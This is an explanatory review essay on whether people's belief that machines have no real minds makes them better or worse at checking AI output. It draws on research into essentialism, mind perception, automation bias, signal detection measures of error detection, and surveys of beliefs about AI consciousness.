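# Does believing that machines have no real minds make people better or worse at overseeing AI?

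## What counts as a belief about machine minds, and what counts as good oversight

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces or does, and correcting, overruling or stopping it when needed. Many of the people who do this work believe that machines, whatever they can do, have no real minds, meaning that they do not think, understand or feel. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether that is true, but whether believing it makes someone a better or worse overseer is a separate, empirical question. It is hard to answer, partly because few researchers have measured both what people believe about machine minds and how well the same people catch errors.

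Suppose a company that buys industrial pumps uses a large language model to draft reports on whether suppliers meet a safety standard. The model is a program that learned to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. A reviewer who is sure that the model "understands nothing" receives a nine-page report and has to sign it off or send it back.

Her belief that the machine has no mind could make her read closely. If it doesn't understand what a pressure rating is, a fluent paragraph is no evidence that it worked out the figures, so she has reason to check the test certificates herself. But the same belief could lead her to sign within two minutes. She may reason that a machine without a mind wants nothing, so it has no supplier to favour and no mistake to hide, and trust it like a pocket calculator, whose totals she stopped checking years ago. Psychologists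 call this trust in machines as accurate and impartial the machine heuristic.

Her belief could also mislead her about which errors to look for. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists "no understanding at all" among the folk theories of AI, the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology. Lin argues that the slogan conflates competence at a task with agency, encouraging people to dismiss real capabilities as parroting. A reviewer who expects parroting will probably look for garbled or copied text, and may be less prepared for a well-constructed argument that relies on the certificate for the wrong pump.

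Some evidence suggests that beliefs of this kind affect how readers judge a text. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) reports that readers' scores for a text's logic followed their opinions about whether AI can reason more closely than they followed the writing. But scoring logic is different from finding errors, because a reader can give a text low marks overall and still miss a specific mistake in it.

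### A hidden nature

The belief that a machine cannot have a mind because of what it is resembles psychological essentialism, which developmental psychologists have studied in children for decades. Psychological essentialism is the intuitive belief that members of a category share a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are, however they look or behave. Gelman's *Childhood Essentialism* reviews tests of this belief. In one, the experimenter describes a porcupine that someone has altered to look like a cactus and asks the child what it is now. In another, the experimenter asks whether a rabbit that grew up among monkeys and never saw another rabbit would rather have carrots or a banana. By the age of four or five, children tend to say that the porcupine is still a porcupine and that the rabbit wants carrots.

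Gelman treats the essence as a placeholder. People feel sure that lions have some inner quality that makes them lions, but they cannot say what it is. Someone who is an essentialist about minds therefore needs no theory of consciousness, and refuting one may not change their view at all. Gelman also insists that essentialism is a claim about how people think, not about how the world is. Calling a person's disbelief in machine minds essentialist only describes how they hold it, so the disbelief may still be correct.

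Adults judge robots in much the same way. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people a picture of a woman and said that she worked in a health-and-wellness store. Some participants read that she was human, and the others read that she was a robot of the near future, indistinguishable from humans in every way and able to do everything human employees do at work. Participants then rated her from 0 to 10 on consciousness, having a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The human averaged 7.01 and the robot 1.72. The gap was wider for ratings of her as a living organism, at 7.62 against 0.95, and people who rated her as less alive also tended to rate her as having less of a mind.

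In a later experiment, the same researchers let some participants rate the woman as a human employee, then told them she was a robot and asked again. Their second ratings of the service were about as low as those of people who had known from the start. As with the porcupine, people judged by the category despite everything they had seen. The robots were imaginary, though, and people may react differently to a real one that has served them well for a year. Participants in the first of these experiments also rated the robot's service lower (5.27 against 6.83), although the description said it was equally able. That score included whether it would serve customers effectively, so denying the robot a mind seems to have lowered what people expected of its work.

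### Disbelief without doubt, and doubt without disbelief

Essentialist disbelief is the conviction that machines, by their nature, cannot have minds, however well they perform. Doubt about competence is the expectation that a system will often be wrong at some task. A long record of good work can remove doubt about competence without changing essentialist disbelief.

Disbelieving that a machine has a mind is different from doubting its output. A chess player who prepares with a computer engine may be certain that it has no mind, yet copy its moves into her notebook without checking them. Her brother may believe that his companion chatbot is fond of him, yet never trust it with his tax return.

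People have often believed both that machines have no minds and that there are things machines will never do, and for a long time they had good reason to. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that Descartes thought no machine could arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people can respond to, and that he took this ability as the mark of reason. Language models have since disproved much of his prediction about what machines could do. Someone who still believes that machines have no minds can now infer rather little from that belief about whether an AI's next report is right.

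The reviewer's "understands nothing" may mean that the model will often get pumps wrong, which would give her a direct reason to check its reports. It may instead mean only that the model has no mind, however good its reports are. That belief gives her no direct reason to check, so it can affect her checking only indirectly, such as through how much authority she grants to fluent prose or whether she thinks a machine can have motives.

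What an overseer says aloud is a poor guide to what she believes about machine minds. She may say that the model "thinks the valve can take 16 bar" without believing that it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, without deciding whether it really has them. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (Datteri, 2024) classes this stance as a decision, not a belief about robot minds, when someone adopts it purely to make predictions. People who do hold a belief may think that a robot's mental states are real, that they belong to a kind of story, that the robot has none, or that the mental words refer to something non-mental in its machinery. Others have no view.

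Having no view is different from disbelieving. Someone who thinks that today's systems lack minds but that a future one might have one disbelieves without being an essentialist. If a questionnaire's only question is whether an AI has a mind, the answers can't distinguish the chess player from someone who would change their answer next year. Datteri observes that human-robot interaction researchers have seldom set out to ask people whether they think robot minds are real.

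### Thinking and feeling

"Mind" is also too coarse a word for what people deny. Mind perception means judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it does. For twenty years, most psychologists who study it have started from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In 2,399 completed web surveys, people compared 13 characters two at a time, including an infant, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked about a single mental capacity, such as which character was more able to feel pain, or about a personal judgment, such as which one the respondent would find it more painful to harm.

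The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding which ratings rise and fall together. The 18 capacities fell into two groups. The first, which they named experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, which they named agency, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and is close to what people usually mean by intelligence. God scored high on agency and low on experience, a combination that a single scale from no mind to full mind could not have shown.

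The two dimensions were also linked to different moral judgments. Perceived agency correlated strongly with how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death (r = 0.82), and perceived experience with how painful it would be to harm the character (r = 0.85).

These dimensions come from average ratings of 13 characters, only one of which was a machine. Experience explained 88 per cent of the variance and agency 8 per cent. Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions, but the distinction between experience and agency still appears in work on current systems. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans granted AIs some agency but rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

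The difference between denying that a model can feel and denying that it is intelligent matters considerably to someone checking its work. Whether the model can feel pain has no bearing on whether it read the right certificate. Denying its intelligence is much closer to doubting its competence, although a determined sceptic can still say that the system produces excellent plans without ever planning.

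### Aversion, appreciation, automation bias, anthropomorphism

Most experiments relevant to oversight measured how people treat machines without measuring their beliefs about machine minds. These studies have their own terms, which authors do not always use consistently.

Algorithm aversion, in the broad sense, is preferring human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) collects more than twenty definitions of the term. Some apply only when people reject an algorithm they know is better. Others cover any general disapproval of algorithms, and a few cover only people who abandon a tool after seeing it make a mistake. The paper uses the strict definition, on which people must know the algorithm is better. In its experiment, participants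 know that the algorithm succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the human expert 60 per cent, and they earn four euros for success, so every choice of the expert counts as aversion. Aversion is always an error only on that strict definition, since a reviewer who distrusts a model because she has no idea how accurate it is may be sensible to do so.

Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced the term in *Algorithm appreciation*, which found across six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included making numerical estimates about an image and forecasting how popular songs would be. This result can be compatible with algorithm aversion, because a person may rely on an algorithm until she sees it err and then stop using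 it. Logg and colleagues pointed out that the influential 2015 paper on aversion, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, was about what people do after seeing an algorithm err, but later writers cited it as if it described how people use algorithms in general.

Automation bias is following an automated aid without enough checking (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it (an error of omission). In the pump office, a reviewer makes the first error if she approves a supplier because the report cites a certificate that belongs to another pump, and the second if she overlooks a lapsed inspection because the report did not flag it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) adds that complacency, a related problem, occurs when people handle several tasks at once. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not prevent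 it. A tired reviewer with six other reports open may therefore check badly for reasons unrelated to her views on machine minds.

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something that is not human. A well-known case is the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, a very simple program to which users attributed understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphism from anthropomorphic design, which is the deliberate use of names, voices, faces or the word "I". Experimenters often vary the design because it is easy to vary, but that alone does not show what participants believe. Freire and colleagues also suggest that knowing they are talking to a computational system may not be enough to stop people responding as though it had a mind. If so, a reviewer could say that an AI has no mind and still respond to it as though it did.

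### Good oversight is neither trust nor distrust

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its processes, outputs or context create a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) likewise asks for a tangible positive effect on outcomes. A favourable or unfavourable attitude towards machines does not make someone a good overseer. The question matters legally in Europe because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act provides for people to oversee high-risk systems.

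By that standard, a sceptical attitude matters only if it changes which outputs people accept. Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. In the most demanding form of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, people intervene on errors and leave sound work alone, so that person and machine do better together than either would alone. Neither high nor low trust achieves this, because people with high trust accept errors and those with low trust reject sound work.

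Asking people how much they trust a system is a weak substitute for watching them use it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between seeing a system as trustworthy, having an attitude of trust towards it, and behaving trustingly. It cites a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgments about as much after advice from either.

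### Sensitivity and criterion

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed studying error detection with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer picks out a signal from noise. In this account, every output gives the checker some impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Wrong outputs usually give a stronger impression than right ones, but some right outputs seem more suspect than some wrong ones. The checker sets a threshold and rejects any output that gives an impression stronger than that.

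Sensitivity is how far apart the right and the wrong outputs look to the checker. The criterion is where the checker draws the line. To estimate them, one needs two rates. A hit is rejecting a wrong output, and a false alarm is rejecting a right one. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the checker cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A lower c means the checker rejects outputs more readily. The formulas assume that the impressions from right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width. This is the basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and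 Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also uses.

Suppose that three reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82 |
| Reviewer B | 15 | 22 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 1.27 | −0.04 | 73 |
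| Reviewer C | 15 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1.96 | 0.30 | 87 |

For A the sum is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. B is suspicious of everything and catches five more errors than A, but also sends back 14 more right outputs. B's sum is 0.67 − (−0.60) = 1.27, practically the same as A's, so B is no better than A at telling errors from right outputs and just sends outputs back more readily. C catches as many errors as B with no more false alarms than A, so only C checks better than A.

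Simpler measures give misleading results. If an experimenter counts only how often people overrule the AI, B looks the most vigilant, with 37 rejections to C's 23. If every output in the experiment is wrong, B and C get the same score. Accuracy is misleading too, because someone who approves all 100 outputs unread makes 80 correct decisions and beats B. With numbers this small, differences between reviewers could also be luck. A's ten catches and C's fifteen differ by about 1.7 standard errors, so a real study needs many more planted errors or many more reviewers.

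B's suspicion can still be reasonable, because how readily a reviewer should reject outputs depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. B misses five errors and rejects 22 good outputs, while A misses ten errors and rejects eight good outputs. B therefore does better than A when a missed error is more than 2.8 times as harmful as a needless rejection. That is easily true for pressure vessels but probably not for restaurant tips. C does better than both, however harmful each kind of mistake is.

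Where the line should go also depends on how accurate the machine is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), in whose model a negative c means readiness to accept advice, finds that a neutral criterion works best when person and AI are about equally accurate, and that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the model in the example improves until only 2 outputs in 100 are wrong. If B keeps the same two rates, B will reject about 27 right outputs to catch one or two wrong ones. An overseer whose suspicion rests on what a machine is, and so does not fade as the machine's record improves, would likewise reject more right outputs for each wrong one caught.

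Sensitivity and criterion can vary separately in real judgments too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others received various kinds of AI support, which was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people who worked alone, but neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Knowing more about the task raised participants' sensitivity but did not affect their criterion.

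*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, with five language models as the overseers. Each had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error that the displayed evidence exposed. The recommendations varied in how much they said about the checking that had supposedly gone into them. The overseers caught 99.3 per cent of the errors when there was no such account and all of them when it was longest. Meanwhile, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. People may not behave like these models, but that overseer would have looked excellent to anyone who counted only the errors caught.

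## What people believe about machine minds, and how firmly

Most people doubt that today's AI systems have conscious experiences. Fewer rule it out, and fewer still believe that no machine could ever have them. The share in each group depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. The surveys did not measure how well the same people check a machine's work, so they can suggest how many overseers believe that no machine could ever be conscious, but not how that belief affects their checking.

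### How the question changes the answer

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026), participants read a description of consciousness and then gave a probability that ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and roughly two-thirds gave an answer above zero. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, reported that two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and she concluded that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". That reading is generous, because someone who put the chance at 2 per cent would count towards the two-thirds. The clearer finding is that the other third gave ChatGPT no chance at all of being conscious.

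Many of the answers above zero may have been very low. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view on the world, for example by seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain. The median estimate of the probability that an AI system with such experience already existed was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers. Dreksler and colleagues could have counted every answer above zero and reported that most Americans see some possibility of consciousness in AI, even though a person who puts the chance at 5 per cent is closer to a sceptic than to a believer.

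The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey lets people say they don't know. In its late-2024 wave, 17 per cent of a national sample of 1,099 Americans believed that sentient robots or AIs existed, 45 per cent believed that they did not, and 38 per cent were not sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). If the only choices had been yes and no, the share denying AI sentience could have been anywhere from 45 to 83 per cent, depending on how the unsure people answered.

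Opinion also changes over time. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, notes that perceptions of AI minds rose between the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but the summary gives no figures from it.

Results differ again when people are asked about past beliefs. Shevlin cites a Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. That third includes anyone who believed it only briefly. Answers also varied by culture, with Arabic speakers much more sceptical than southern Europeans, so American figures are a poor guide to overseers elsewhere.

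### What people mean when they say "it thinks"

Shevlin distinguishes two ways of saying that a chatbot is "worried about the deadline". The attribution is ironic if the speaker does not mean it literally, as when talking about a character in a novel, and unironic if the speaker would stand by it on reflection. He suspects that many users of companion chatbots fall somewhere between the two, or do not know how seriously they mean it.

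In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether people believe that robots really have the mental states attributed to them. Building on Datteri's work, they call an ordinary person's assumption about this a "folk-ontological stance". Realists believe that robots have genuine mental states, anti-realists believe that they have none, and agnostics have no settled view. The researchers gave 66 Swedish speakers a statement of each position and asked which best fitted their own view. For today's robots, 47 chose "Today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions", 16 said that they didn't know and 3 chose realism.

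Many anti-realists explained their answer by saying that robots are programmed or lack biology or consciousness. Several allowed that a robot could simulate thinking but insisted that the underlying process was different in kind. This view is close to essentialist disbelief, because better simulation would not change it.

Thellman and colleagues then tested how firmly people held their views on what robots could have in principle. Participants rated 15 claims about thinking, such as "Insects can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system", and chose a stance again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. But the claims contained no new information about what robots can do. The result shows that people rarely change their stance after a few minutes of reflection, but the study didn't test whether a year of working beside a capable system would change it.

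The same paper borrows a distinction from philosophy between belief and acceptance. Belief is an involuntary feeling that something is true, while acceptance is a decision to treat it as true for some purpose. An employer who tells reviewers to treat the model as a tool can get them to accept that it has no mind without changing what they feel when it writes back. Belief and acceptance could have different effects on how reviewers check the model's work.

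### "Even if ultrasophisticated"

Giger, Piçarra and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the Beliefs in Human Nature Uniqueness Scale*, built a questionnaire that comes close to measuring essentialist disbelief directly. Every item begins "Even if ultrasophisticated, a robot will", and respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The five items in the final version are that the robot will never feel the same emotions as a human, never use language in the same way, never have consciousness, never have morality, and always be a mechanical imitation of a human being. Because the items apply even to an ultrasophisticated robot, someone who agrees can't be relying only on the failings of present machines.

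In a sample of 330 people, average agreement with statements denying that machines have a given capacity was 5.33 for emotions, 4.99 for consciousness, 4.69 for morality and 4.26 for language. The language score was barely above the midpoint, and opinions varied most on that item. The researchers submitted the paper in March 2023, so most of these answers probably date from before chatbots became familiar. Because every item is a denial, people who tend to agree with any statement will also look like firm disbelievers.

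The scale has not yet been shown to predict behaviour. Across seven studies with 1,044 Portuguese participants, Giger and colleagues compared scores only with what participants said about themselves or about robots. High scorers had more negative attitudes towards robots with human traits and less interest in science fiction. They were also slightly more religious, but with a correlation of 0.18, religiosity accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores.

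One of these comparisons bears on oversight. A hundred people filled in the scale, watched a short video of a robot (under two minutes), and rated the robot for warmth and competence. People who scored higher on the scale tended to rate the robot as less warm (r = −0.34). The correlation with competence was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.19), which may mean that people can deny a robot a human nature without thinking it bad at its job. With only 100 participants, however, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.37 to zero, so the scale may also partly measure doubt about competence. Participants also didn't have to find mistakes in the robot's work.

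*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments with 3,455 participants in total. Participants imagined dealing with future systems whose behaviour, appearance and functioning nobody could distinguish from a human's. On average, they still attributed very little consciousness to these systems, about as much as to an ant and far less than to a chimpanzee.

People did attribute more consciousness to an AI when experts said the system was conscious, when they had formed an emotional bond with it, when it had a body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. The largest increase came from a story in which the AI had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories. This fits the essentialism that Gelman describes in children, who think a porcupine remains a porcupine however its appearance is changed. If people judge a thing mainly by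 its origin, they can credit an AI that used to be human with a human's consciousness. But the belief that AI isn't conscious weakened when experts disagreed with it, so it is less rigid than the ant comparison suggests.

The averages also hide a split over the most advanced systems. Many participants gave these systems very low ratings and others gave them very high ones, so calling the public sceptical describes neither group well.

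Many people can also imagine a machine that does everything a human does but feels nothing. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, an older experiment, 68 of 94 people found such a humanoid conceivable. For them, how well a machine works is not evidence of whether it is conscious.

### What contact with chatbots changes

Using chatbots may weaken people's disbelief in machine minds. Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. But a single survey can't show which came first, and people who already feel they are talking to someone may come back more often.

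The AIMS data suggest that greater familiarity with AI doesn't always go with seeing more mind in it. Alongside the national sample, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The Prolific group knew AI much better, and 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29 per cent of the national sample. Yet fewer of them believed that sentient AIs exist (11 per cent against 17), and more denied it (64 per cent against 45). Their statistical breakdown suggests that exposure to news and stories about AI went with seeing more mind in it, as in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, but that other differences between the groups, most of them unmeasured, outweighed this.

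Experiments can test the effect of exposure to AI better than surveys can, because the researcher decides who is exposed. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 doctoral thesis covering eleven experiments, Jacobs examined how exposure to language models affected people's views of minds in general. Afterwards, participants rated their own capacity to think and feel more highly and were less inclined to regard such capacities as uniquely human. This doesn't show that they saw more mind in the chatbot, since someone can stop thinking that fear is uniquely human by considering animals. Still, belief in human uniqueness, which Giger's scale measures as a stable trait, changed during an experiment.

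*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's emotional expression and signs of self-reflection affected how conscious people thought it was more than its apparent knowledge did. The same feature sometimes raised one person's rating and lowered another's. For example, a model that says "I may be fooling myself about this figure" could strike one reviewer as thoughtful and another as imitating thoughtfulness. Accurate reports about pumps would probably do little to change either reviewer's view of whether the model is conscious.

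The June issue of the *Digital Minds Newsletter*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, reported two events of 2026 that show how far apart the extremes are. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* states that AI systems have no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not understand what they produce. A Catholic reviewer who accepts this on the Church's authority has no reason to reconsider when the next model performs better. The biologist Richard Dawkins, by contrast, declared Anthropic's Claude conscious after talking to it for three days.

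Between these extremes, people form their views from whatever information they have. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups on how laypeople think chatbots work. Participants based their theories on terms such as "machine learning", their own experience with chatbots, and comparisons with familiar objects, and these theories shaped how they used the chatbots. Such a view can change when a comparison stops fitting. For example, a user who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine that writes in full sentences may reconsider after it solves a problem that appears nowhere on the web. Focus groups can't show how common each theory is, or whether any of them makes people better at catching errors.

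### Moving the goalposts

Dawkins accused sceptics of shifting the standard whenever a machine meets it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Dawkins had confused intelligence with consciousness. Both complaints can be fair, depending on what a sceptic believed beforehand.

If a machine writes a good complex novel, someone who thought that doing so required feeling can conclude either that the machine feels or that writing such a novel never required feeling. Both conclusions are consistent with what happened, and people draw the second kind whenever they discover that a test was measuring something else. Many Americans will face this choice. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task in the survey for which a majority of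 AI researchers thought this.

An overseer who believes that machines feel nothing has a reason to distrust an AI's verdicts if she also thinks that judging well requires feeling. If she later decides that it doesn't, she loses that reason, though she would still answer a questionnaire about machine consciousness the same way.

Her belief is protected from evidence if she treats every success this way and can name nothing that would count against her. Even that can be reasonable. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue is right to be unmoved by clever conversation, just as no performance would persuade a doctor that an actor playing a diabetic needs insulin. Evidence about tissue would change that person's mind. The worry is about people who have no such theory and demand more each time a machine succeeds. Jacobs's participants instead gave up some of their belief in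 human uniqueness after exposure to language models.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Two research groups asked the same people about today's machines and about what is possible. This is the best way to distinguish essentialist disbelief from an estimate about current technology.

| Survey | What machines might have | Deny that today's machines have it | Say that machines cannot have it | Second group as a share of the first |
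|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, national sample | Sentience | 45% | 25% | 56% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Prolific sample | Sentience | 64% | 25% | 39% |
| Thellman and colleagues | Thoughts and intentions | 71% | 52% | 72% |

The last column is based on the assumption that anyone who thinks machines could never have a trait also thinks they don't have it now. On that assumption, about 40 to 70 per cent of people who think no present machine has a mind also think no machine could ever have one. The Swedish figure comes from a convenience sample of only 66 people, so the American figures deserve more weight.

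Dreksler and colleagues asked instead for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience. The public's median answer was 25 per cent and the mean was 37. These two numbers limit how many people can have been certain. Suppose that a share p of respondents answered 100 per cent. A median of 25 means that half the answers were 25 or higher, so the mean is lowest when the bottom half all answered 0 and the rest of the top half all answered 25:

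lowest possible mean = 100p + 25(0.5 − p) = 12.5 + 75p

Given the public's median answer and its mean of 37, at most about a third of the public was certain that no AI will ever have experiences. For the AI researchers, whose median was 10 and mean was 29, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 26 per cent.

Roughly a quarter of Americans, and about half of those who deny that present systems are sentient, seem to hold something like essentialist disbelief. The other half of the deniers think a sentient machine is possible or are unsure, and experience could change their estimate. A quarter may be too high, because some people may answer "not possible" because they doubt engineers' ability, not because of a view about the nature of machines. Some of the 40 per cent who were unsure whether sentient AI is possible may lean the other way.

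In both American samples, 25 per cent said that sentient AI was impossible, even though the Prolific group was 19 percentage points more likely to deny that sentient AI exists today. This would make sense if familiarity with AI changes people's views of current systems but not their convictions about the nature of machines. But the two samples also differed in education, politics and religion, and the match could be a coincidence.

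## The case that disbelief keeps people careful

People accept most of what knowledgeable colleagues tell them. If an engineer says that a pump's test certificate is in order, a reviewer will probably believe her, and for good reasons. The engineer has presumably looked at the certificate, would be embarrassed to be wrong, and would say so if she were unsure. These reasons all depend on her having a mind. A reviewer who thinks that a language model has no mind can't assume that it looked, that it cares about being wrong, or that it knows when it is unsure, and should therefore check its report, however well it reads.

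This worry dates back to the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s and which gave the ELIZA effect its name. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever that the impression of understanding soon wore off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance doesn't prove the impression right, and may only make the ELIZA effect stronger. If so, users of current models need their own scepticism more than ELIZA's users did, because the illusion seldom breaks on its own.

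Critics of anthropomorphic language want to prevent the impression from forming. The linguist Emily Bender objects to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests the model perceives things. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which she co-authored, replaces "AI" with "probabilistic automation" and collects arguments against describing such systems in human terms. One is that human-like descriptions create a false sense of what a system can do, which is most dangerous in areas like medical diagnosis. Another is that people who see a system as intelligent assume it has abilities it has never demonstrated. That assumption is often reasonable when made about people. An engineer who can explain pressure ratings clearly can nearly always copy a number from a table, but a model's clear explanation is weaker evidence that it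 copied the number correctly.

Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* gives another example. People can usually say whether they have read a particular book, but according to the article, a chatbot has no more information about whether the book was in its own training data than about whether it was in a competitor's. A reviewer who asks a model where it learned something, and accepts the answer as she would from a colleague, has not verified the source.

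### From a friendly voice to an unread certificate

According to this argument, a human-like cue, such as a name or a voice, leads people to perceive a mind in a system, which makes them trust it and therefore check its output less. Disbelief is supposed to break this chain early, because someone who is sure that machines have no minds can hear a friendly voice without concluding that the system has a mind.

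Freire and colleagues connect the end of this chain to what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own judgment. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave let 1,372 people consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning puzzles, and varied whether its advice was right. People with access to faulty advice did worse than people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. These experiments show that people do over-rely on AI, but Freire and colleagues note that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause this. They also caution that the relationship between anthropomorphism and trust "is not straightforward".

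Inie and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of robots unanimously gave wrong answers to a simple visual task, and children aged seven to nine tended to repeat them. The robots acted like a group of people, but the children may have been responding to the unanimity rather than to any mind they saw in the robots.

### A car called Iris

In the best-known test of the chain, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014, *The Mind in the Machine*) assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The rest had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and given a female gender, and a recorded human voice explained its features. During the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers designed the crash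 to be virtually unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault.

| | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust, as participants reported it | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash (heart rate and startle) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Time spent looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

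People saw more mind in Iris than in the nameless self-driving car, and they stayed calmer with Iris during the crash. They also trusted Iris more on a score that combined calmness with reported trust (p = 0.02), and perceived mind statistically accounted for the link between the type of car and trust. The scores for trust, calmness and blame are standardised, so zero is about average for the whole group.

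The evidence that perceiving a mind increases trust is weaker than this suggests. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars (p = 0.14), so the difference in the combined score depends heavily on heart rate and startle, and a pleasant voice may affect those simply by calming people. The measure of perceived mind is also ambiguous. Participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. Someone certain that cars have no minds could still say that a car plans routes well, so some of the increase in these ratings may reflect perceived competence.

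This experiment's closest measure of oversight was the time people spent looking away, which was practically the same in both self-driving cars. People hardly looked away in either, so there was little room for a difference. Time spent looking away rose more, from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent, when the car could drive itself, whether or not it had a name.

The results on blame support the argument more. Participants blamed Iris less than the nameless car, and an overseer who makes excuses for a machine may be slow to look for its faults. However, the car was not at fault in this crash.

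### Hearing the answer read aloud

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a reviewer's work, because their participants judged the information that a system gave them. The 2,165 participants, Americans aged 18 to 90, received prepared answers from a program that imitated a language model. Some only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The system introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

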